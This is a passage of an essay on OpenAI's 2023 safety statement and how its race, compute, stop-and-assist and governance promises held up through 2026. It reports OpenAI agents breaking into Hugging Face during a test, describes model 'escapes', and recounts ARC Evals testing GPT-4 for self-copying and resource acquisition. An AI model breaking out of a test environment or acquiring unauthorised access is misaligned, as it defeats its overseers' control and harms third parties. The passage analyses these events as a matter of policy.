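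By November, DeepCent is three months behind, and China offers large concessions in return for a treaty to pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why they should stop when they are winning. They could not slow down in September because their lead was too small, and now that it is growing they see no need to. The story is fiction and proves nothing about real companies, but it convincingly shows how Alexander's last condition could fail, since a lead improves safety only if the people who have it are willing to give it up.

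The same team has since published *AI 2040: Plan A*, its proposal for what should happen instead, in which safety no longer depends on one company's lead. As Rodriguez and Cox summarise it, the United States and China agree to ban runaway intelligence explosions and verify that both sides comply. Superintelligence arrives in 2040, after a decade of cautious alignment work.

### The compute argument and the chip plan

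One reader noticed that Altman's note already contained the compute argument. The same reader complained that it was the only one of the three arguments Alexander had not really answered.

The two versions differ a little. Altman's is mainly about hardware, because if AGI comes soon, there will be fewer chips for it to exploit, while Alexander's is mainly about algorithms that an AI could discover. Alexander also leaves out Altman's point about coordination, which has some force because a handful of companies can agree on a slowdown more easily than dozens can.

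The complaint that Alexander doesn't answer the compute argument is correct. His examples of rivals catching up address the argument about leads, and his worry that a government might ignore an AI crisis matters most for the fire alarm argument. His doubts that later time is valuable and that everyone will behave well apply to all three arguments. But he never asks whether doing more AI research now would slow the takeoff.

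In a later discussion on LessWrong, one commenter objected that companies can't choose a slow takeoff, because its speed depends mostly on the technology. The thread also contains a calculation with made-up odds. It assumes that if takeoff will be fast regardless and alignment is hard, speeding up lowers humanity's chance of survival from 1 percent to zero. If overhangs matter a lot and alignment is merely tricky, speeding up raises the chance from 5 to 50 percent. If both worlds are equally likely, the chance of survival is 25 percent with speeding up and 3 percent with holding back. Nearly all of the benefit comes from the assumed jump from 5 to 50 percent, which is what the two sides disagree about.

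Another commenter guessed that a pause would gain six months now and lose three later. If so, going fast loses two months now for each month it gains later, so it is worthwhile only if p × v is greater than 2.

Altman soon gave people reason to doubt that he relied on the argument. In February 2024, news reports such as Fortune's *Sam Altman's $7 trillion AI chip dream* described his plan to raise up to $7 trillion to make more AI chips. *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that more chips would mean a larger overhang, which Altman had said he wanted to avoid. Even one percent of the money would nearly double the previous year's spending on chip-making equipment.

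Alexander returned to the subject that month in *Sam Altman wants $7 trillion*. He estimated that each generation of GPT cost about thirty times as much to train as the last, so a model three generations beyond GPT-4 would cost around $2 trillion. He preferred to let the chip supply grow through ordinary investment over decades, which would leave more time to prepare. He noted that Altman had once used the slow growth of the chip supply to defend OpenAI's pace and was now trying to expand that supply in one large jump. It seemed to him that OpenAI cared about safety, but only as far as this was compatible with scaling up as fast as possible.

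The charge of inconsistency is fair, but it doesn't show that the compute argument was wrong. Zvi Mowshowitz went further and wrote that the plan invalidated the "entire justification for OpenAI's strategy". That is too strong, because the 2023 statement rests mostly on learning from weaker systems, and someone could accept that argument without worrying about overhangs.

One of Altman's defenders in the Effective Altruism Forum comments suggested that he wanted special chips for OpenAI, to give it a bigger lead and more control at the decisive moment. Another commenter replied that he seemed to be proposing more chip factories around the world, which would not give OpenAI exclusive access. *I'd also take $7 trillion*, a LessWrong post, similarly argued that building chips in places like the United Arab Emirates undermined the case for an American lead. A more plausible defence was that Altman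 thinks faster AI is good for people alive today and accepts more risk to get it, but this is a different argument and does not fix the one about compute.

The later data-centre boom further weakened the argument. *Thoughts on the AI buildout* quotes Altman's ambition to create a factory that can produce "a gigawatt of new AI infrastructure every week". In 2024, Alexander had estimated that training a model two full generations beyond GPT-4 would take about ten gigawatts, which Altman's factory would supply in about ten weeks. *Thoughts on the AI buildout* also calculates that Nvidia's 2025 earnings could pay for the last three years of investment by TSMC, the main manufacturer of its chips. The industry can therefore afford to expand much faster than it has.

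Alexander's premise that computing power grows visibly has held up, since giant data centres are hard to hide. His premise that it grows slowly looks much weaker. In September 2026, OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern". If there are still easy algorithmic improvements to find, AI researchers may find them when there is an enormous stock of chips to run them on, which is the situation the compute argument said going fast now would prevent.

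### The alarm of July 2026

OpenAI disclosed its agents' break-in at Hugging Face on 21 July 2026. Nobody died, and OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot".

This was close to what the fire alarm argument predicts, and people took it much more seriously than they had taken the Bing chatbot's threats in 2023. Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". A week after the disclosure, the employees published *Pacing the Frontier*. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) lists Pachocki and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, among the signatories. The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI development. As the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* explains, companies and countries would need a way to check that others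 were keeping to an agreement.

In August, Congressman Josh Gottheimer backed the letter and called for mandatory rules, citing escapes by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models (Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, 2026). In September, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged the companies to agree immediately on a joint framework for pacing (New York State Assembly, 2026).

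However, the break-in was only one cause of this response. In June, before OpenAI disclosed anything, Anthropic had already called for a globally coordinated way to pause. The response was also more modest than the one in Alexander's argument. The letter did not ask any company to slow down yet, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the signatories he had spoken to wanted the option to pause later, rather than a pause now. On 8 September the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, rejected even that. "We can't pause," he said, because China wouldn't, and if China pulled ahead on AI, "nothing else matters" (Axios).

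The incident also doesn't show that going fast was worthwhile. It would show that only if OpenAI's speed had put more time between the alarm and the real danger, and there is little sign that it did. Altman and Pachocki expect AI to be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028, only twenty months after the alarm. Such AI would not yet be the superintelligence Alexander had in mind, but it could bring superintelligence much closer, and governments would then have far less than five years to prepare.

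## How far could OpenAI's promises be believed?

### The cynical readings

In his versions of the race, compute and fire alarm arguments, Alexander assumes that OpenAI had thought hard about safety and decided that speed would help. He also considers a simpler explanation, that OpenAI may be a normal corporation that wants to make money and publishes nice-sounding statements to defuse criticism. He passes on an even more cynical theory from the writer Brian Chau, that OpenAI's warnings are advertising. In this theory, people ignore a company that calls itself exciting and innovative because they hear a boast. A warning that its products might take over the world sounds humble, but it leads people to conclude that the products must be very impressive.

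Alexander was unsure whether this was too cynical. He pointed out that OpenAI had talked about the danger since 2015, when it was a nonprofit with no product to sell, so Chau's theory can't explain where the concern came from. But a sincere worry can still be good publicity. One of Alexander's readers guessed that OpenAI's leaders didn't believe in alignment research and used the statement to keep worried employees happy. Another thought the statement had to excite investors without enraging people who fear AI. It is hard to choose between these theories, because a sincere company might have published much the same text.

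Alexander puts more weight on OpenAI's record. In the early 2010s, he writes, people worried about alignment wanted to leave DeepMind alone so it could go slowly and avoid hype. In his account, Musk ruined this plan by founding OpenAI, and after he left, the remaining team did everything it could to provoke a race. Alexander says OpenAI never gave a good explanation for this, so he has to wonder if they are just the kind of people who would do that. If so, he thinks almost any amount of cynicism would be justified.

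One commenter replied that Nvidia, the big technology companies and academia had never agreed to this plan, and that most of them had barely heard of alignment. There was also more of an explanation than Alexander acknowledged. *OpenAI Nonprofit Buyout*, which he published on Astral Codex Ten in March 2025, recounts how DeepMind ran short of money and sold itself to Google, which Musk didn't trust with AGI. This explains why someone might have wanted a second laboratory, but not why it had to move so fast.

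Alexander disliked his own conclusion, because people at OpenAI had been kind to him. But so had people at FTX, and he thinks many of them believed they were working for the greater good. He wishes he had applied to FTX the rule that when a likeable founder says all the right things but his company is aggressive and seems to cut corners, people should consider that he may be lying, or that his plan may spiral out of control before he gets to the part where he does good. The second possibility fits OpenAI better, because OpenAI sped up AI openly, while FTX hid a fraud. Speeding up AI could end badly even if everyone involved were honest.

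A commenter who had worked at a famous hospital argued that people's kindness is weak evidence of how their organisation will behave. The hospital used sharp practices to raise its income and to protect staff who had harmed patients, yet nearly everyone the commenter knew there was kind and conscientious. They were sincerely kind to one another, but treated outsiders as the hospital's interests required. The commenter advised Alexander to ignore how nice AI executives were to him and judge their organisations by what they did.

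### Thanking a company you distrust

Alexander nevertheless ends by saying that people like him will thank OpenAI, hope that it is telling the truth, help it turn its words into real commitments, and hold it to them. They don't have to like the company or stop preparing for it to betray them, but he thinks they should accept this win. He speculates that the statement may have come about because Microsoft embarrassed OpenAI by releasing an unfinished GPT-4 as the Bing chatbot, and safety researchers used the opportunity to present their ideas. He says that if this is even slightly true, it is really encouraging.

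One reader commented on Astral Codex Ten that Alexander's post was excellent until the end, where it reached a conclusion that none of its points supported. The reader proposed that companies pursue profit as far as they can, and that the people in them persuade themselves this is good. This would explain the conduct of ExxonMobil and Bankman-Fried, as well as OpenAI's whole history. It would also mean that OpenAI's statement was nonsense, even if the people who wrote it believed it.

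I think it is consistent to welcome a promise and doubt it. Suppose Alexander had put the chance that OpenAI would slow down when it mattered at 20 percent, and the statement raised this to 25 percent. The statement would be good news, but he should still expect OpenAI not to slow down. That increase would be right if a company that meant to slow down were a third more likely to publish such a statement than one that did not. On the commenter's theory, both kinds of company would publish it, so it should not change anyone's mind. Any company can easily make a vague promise, so a promise is better evidence if an insincere company would lose something by making it.

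A promise can also be useful even if it isn't evidence of sincerity, because employees, journalists and courts can quote it later. That is enough reason to thank OpenAI and press it for more. But Alexander goes too far in his last lines when he calls the statement a commitment to go from "safety laggard to safety model", because much of what he praised was a list of things that Altman thought important or that "may be important" at some point.

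In *AI #2* (2023), Zvi Mowshowitz called the statement a step forward that exceeded his expectations, but he expected its alignment plans to fail when it counted. He wrote that OpenAI had made similar statements before while doing great damage, and he saw no reason for this to change. He remarked that things like the Charter and the profit cap "have a way of changing, including at OpenAI".

Commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of Akash's post were harsher. One said readers should treat company statements as biased arguments at best and dangerous propaganda at worst, and read them only to learn what the companies were planning. Another warned that even costly actions don't guarantee that a company will stay committed. The oil company BP invested in cleaner energy but reversed course within a few years, when its chief executive said the conversation had moved on to energy security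 and affordability. This is a good reason to want promises that a company can't easily withdraw when they become expensive.

### The stop-and-assist clause

In its Charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Alexander asked who decides whether a project has that chance, what counts as AGI, and which projects are value-aligned and safety-conscious. The Charter names no judge, so the decision is left to OpenAI, which would have the most to lose by deciding that the condition had been met.

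The definition of AGI is a particular problem because OpenAI has used more than one. In the Charter, AGI means highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, whereas in the 2023 statement it means systems that are generally smarter than humans. A shortage of robots could delay AGI in the Charter's sense for years after AGI in the 2023 sense had arrived. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft showed how awkward it is to attach consequences to the word. Under one clause, Microsoft would have lost its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison (2026) traced the clause's changing wording until the clause apparently ended in April 2026.

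The promise is also weakest in a close race. Suppose OpenAI and a rival each have a 60 percent chance of building AGI within two years. The rival meets the promise's typical condition, but OpenAI can reply that it expects to build AGI first. Yet the promise is supposed to keep developers from skipping safety work, which they are most tempted to do in a close race.

As a remedy, Alexander proposed a trigger-action plan, in which OpenAI would specify in advance what would activate the promise and how it would respond. For example, OpenAI could name five outside experts and ask them every six months about its rivals' chances. If three of them thought a qualifying rival's chances had passed 50 percent, OpenAI would stop training larger models within thirty days and offer the rival its safety staff. People could still dispute the experts' judgment, but OpenAI could not change the test after seeing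 the result. Alexander compared such a plan to ExxonMobil binding itself to change course when warming passed 1.5 degrees.

Even a clear plan needs someone who can enforce it, and one commenter doubted that OpenAI's Charter was legally binding. The commenter suggested copying conservation groups that buy the development rights to land without buying the land. A safety organisation could pay OpenAI not to do certain research and sue if it broke the agreement. This would be expensive, because OpenAI would want compensation for the profits it gave up, and the organisation would still need enough money to make the threat of a lawsuit believable.

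State governments later obtained some promises without paying. In October 2025 OpenAI needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to object to its restructuring. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the restructured company must publish the Charter, which describes the principles it will use to carry out its mission, and a San Francisco court settles any disputes. Not For Private Gain, a campaign by a former OpenAI employee and several advocacy groups, reports in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) that a lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office called the Charter one of the key concessions. The campaign points out that the stop-and-assist clause would legally bind the company only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, and it isn't.

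The clause was still on OpenAI's website in September 2026, when Not For Private Gain (2026) asked OpenAI to confirm its commitment to the clause and describe any preparations. The campaign did not argue that anyone had triggered the clause. But Altman had said in an interview that he expected OpenAI to have a system he would call AGI by the end of the year. If he was right, OpenAI's closest rivals could hardly be more than two years away from AGI themselves, so whether the clause applied would depend on who was ahead and which rivals counted as safety-conscious.

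Altman left the clause out of *Our principles* in April 2026. He wrote instead that OpenAI would sometimes need to collaborate with other AGI efforts on serious safety problems. That is a more realistic response to a close race than handing over to one winner, but he didn't specify what would trigger the collaboration or promise that OpenAI would stop competing. He also promised to be transparent about when and why OpenAI's principles change, though he didn't mention the Charter.

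Alexander had set himself a reminder to check on 1 March 2024 whether his request "ever went anywhere". An unofficial index of his posts that mention *Altman* lists no follow-up from that month, but the index is incomplete. It omits his February 2024 post on the chip plan, so the lack of a listed follow-up is only weak evidence that he forgot. In that post, two weeks before the reminder was due, he concluded that OpenAI cared about safety only as far as it was compatible with scaling up. As for his request, advocates were still asking OpenAI in 2026 how it would put the clause into practice.

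### Independent audits

Alexander suspected that Altman's recommendation of independent audits referred to ARC Evals, a new project by alignment researchers to test whether models were dangerous. He was roughly right. Two weeks later, in a safety document published with GPT-4, OpenAI reported that ARC Evals had tested whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources without human help, and had found it ineffective at this. But the testers had worked with earlier versions of the model and could not train it further to bring out hidden abilities. In July 2023, OpenAI and six other companies promised the White House that outsiders would test their systems before release.

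The time for testing then shrank. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some staff and outside testers only days to examine its newest models. One person who had tested GPT-4 said they were given six months. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly through automation. This may be true of automated tests, but people also need time to think of new ways a model might fail.

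In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations, including METR (formerly ARC Evals), to place assessors inside the company. The assessors publish their own findings, which makes this the closest OpenAI has come to what Altman recommended. But OpenAI agrees the scope of the work with them, and can redact confidential information and ask for delays in publication.

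Mowshowitz thought Altman's other suggestion, outside review before training, was much more important, because he thought a really dangerous AI could escape control while people were still testing it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, which supports his view.

### Limits on computing power

Altman said only that developers might need to agree on a limit on computing power at some point, which was hardly a promise. No such agreement followed. When Altman and Pachocki proposed their international body in June 2026, they set no limit for OpenAI.

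Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tells Investors It Has Computing Advantage Over Anthropic* (2026) reports that OpenAI told investors it had outpaced Anthropic by adding computing capacity "rapidly and consistently". In *Our principles*, Altman explained that OpenAI buys so much capacity because it wants everyone to have cheap AI. This is a partial defence, since computers that answer users' questions are not training new models. But a company can use many of the same chips for both, so the purchases make a later limit on training harder to check and more expensive to accept.

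### Standards for stopping

OpenAI did more about the public standards that Altman wanted. In December 2023, it published the first version of its Preparedness Framework, which described how it would track and protect against catastrophic risks, and said it would keep revising the document (OpenAI, 2023). OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version, covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. In each area, a model that reaches "High" or "Critical" capability triggers safeguards.

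The Preparedness Framework is the closest thing OpenAI has to a trigger-action plan, and it had an effect in August 2026, when OpenAI slowed its work on Astra because of the model's hacking ability. But the most important part was missing. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had pointed out that OpenAI had not yet specified its response to the Critical level, which it intended to do before any model reached that level. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI then classed Astra as Critical without having updated the framework, and had to improvise the safeguards. OpenAI had also missed its own target of reviewing the framework at least once a year.

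OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it rewrote the framework to focus on the most important risks and set clearer requirements. It also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change and to check that it would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. Even so, this provision weakens the framework when a careless rival makes it harder for OpenAI to be cautious.

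In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with Californian and European law. OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation and included practices that went beyond the law. Not For Private Gain objects that the new document omits some of the strongest commitments, including the promise to stop developing a model that reaches the Critical level. California can fine OpenAI for breaking the new framework, but OpenAI can still rewrite the stronger promises it left out.

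### The profit cap and the nonprofit

OpenAI's structure looked like the most solid part of the 2023 statement because it already existed. Early investors could earn at most a hundred times their investment, and a nonprofit board could override the company's commercial interests. In June 2023 Altman told an interviewer that people shouldn't trust any one person with this technology, and that the board's ability to fire him was important.

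The board fired Altman in November 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The board had the legal power to remove him, but it could not keep him out when the staff and investors on whom the company depended opposed it. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who had reviewed drafts of "Planning for AGI and Beyond", lost their seats. A scholar interviewed by Fortune (2026) argued that the directors' attempt to make OpenAI safer had made it less safe, because the board members and leading researchers who cared most about safety had since left.

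In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also consider a stated public purpose. It said it needed more capital than it had imagined and that investors wanted ordinary shares. The nonprofit would have become a separate charity. Alexander's March 2025 post on the plan, which relies on an unnamed outside expert, is much less friendly than his 2023 post. He calls the directors "hand-picked Altman loyalists", describes their duty to put humanity first as a fig leaf, and names an imaginary buyer Altman Skulduggery, Inc.

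The post also explains how the deal could make financial sense. Suppose OpenAI is worth $30 billion under the nonprofit and $100 billion without it. A new company could buy it with 40 percent of its own shares, worth $40 billion after the sale. The nonprofit would gain $10 billion, and the other shareholders would get $60 billion for nothing. But Astral Codex Ten questions whether any price would be fair, since the nonprofit's mission was to create AI for humanity's benefit, not to do $40 billion of good charity work.

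The outcome in October 2025 was better than the post had led readers to expect, largely because the attorneys general intervened. The nonprofit kept 26 percent of the company, a stake then worth about $130 billion, and the sole power to appoint the company's directors. On safety and security, the directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can stop a release even when OpenAI's own thresholds would allow it. On other matters, commercial interests no longer have to give way to the mission, and the California agreement contains nothing like the old power to cancel shareholders' equity.

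OpenAI has dropped its profit cap. In a letter to employees in May 2025, Altman wrote that the cap had made sense when one AGI project seemed likely to dominate, but not in a world with many AGI companies. This doesn't address his reason for having the cap in 2023, that unlimited profits might tempt OpenAI to risk a catastrophe, and competition makes that temptation worse. The nonprofit will also receive extra shares if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within fifteen years, and Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this gives the nonprofit a reason to prefer speed.

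OpenAI has also changed how it describes its mission. Fortune (2026) found six changes in nine years of tax filings, and the last removed every reference to safety. OpenAI said the new wording served the same goal of benefiting humanity, which is a reasonable reading. But the wording matters more now that directors must judge safety questions by the mission alone.

Some evidence suggests that the committee uses its power. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 that it had formally asked for model delays twice, had caused other delays by requesting more information, and had met no resistance. But its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the committee had its own staff. Kolter was also the only director of the nonprofit who did not sit on the company's board. OpenAI had to add a second such director by late October 2026, and had not done so when Not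 For Private Gain published its report in September.
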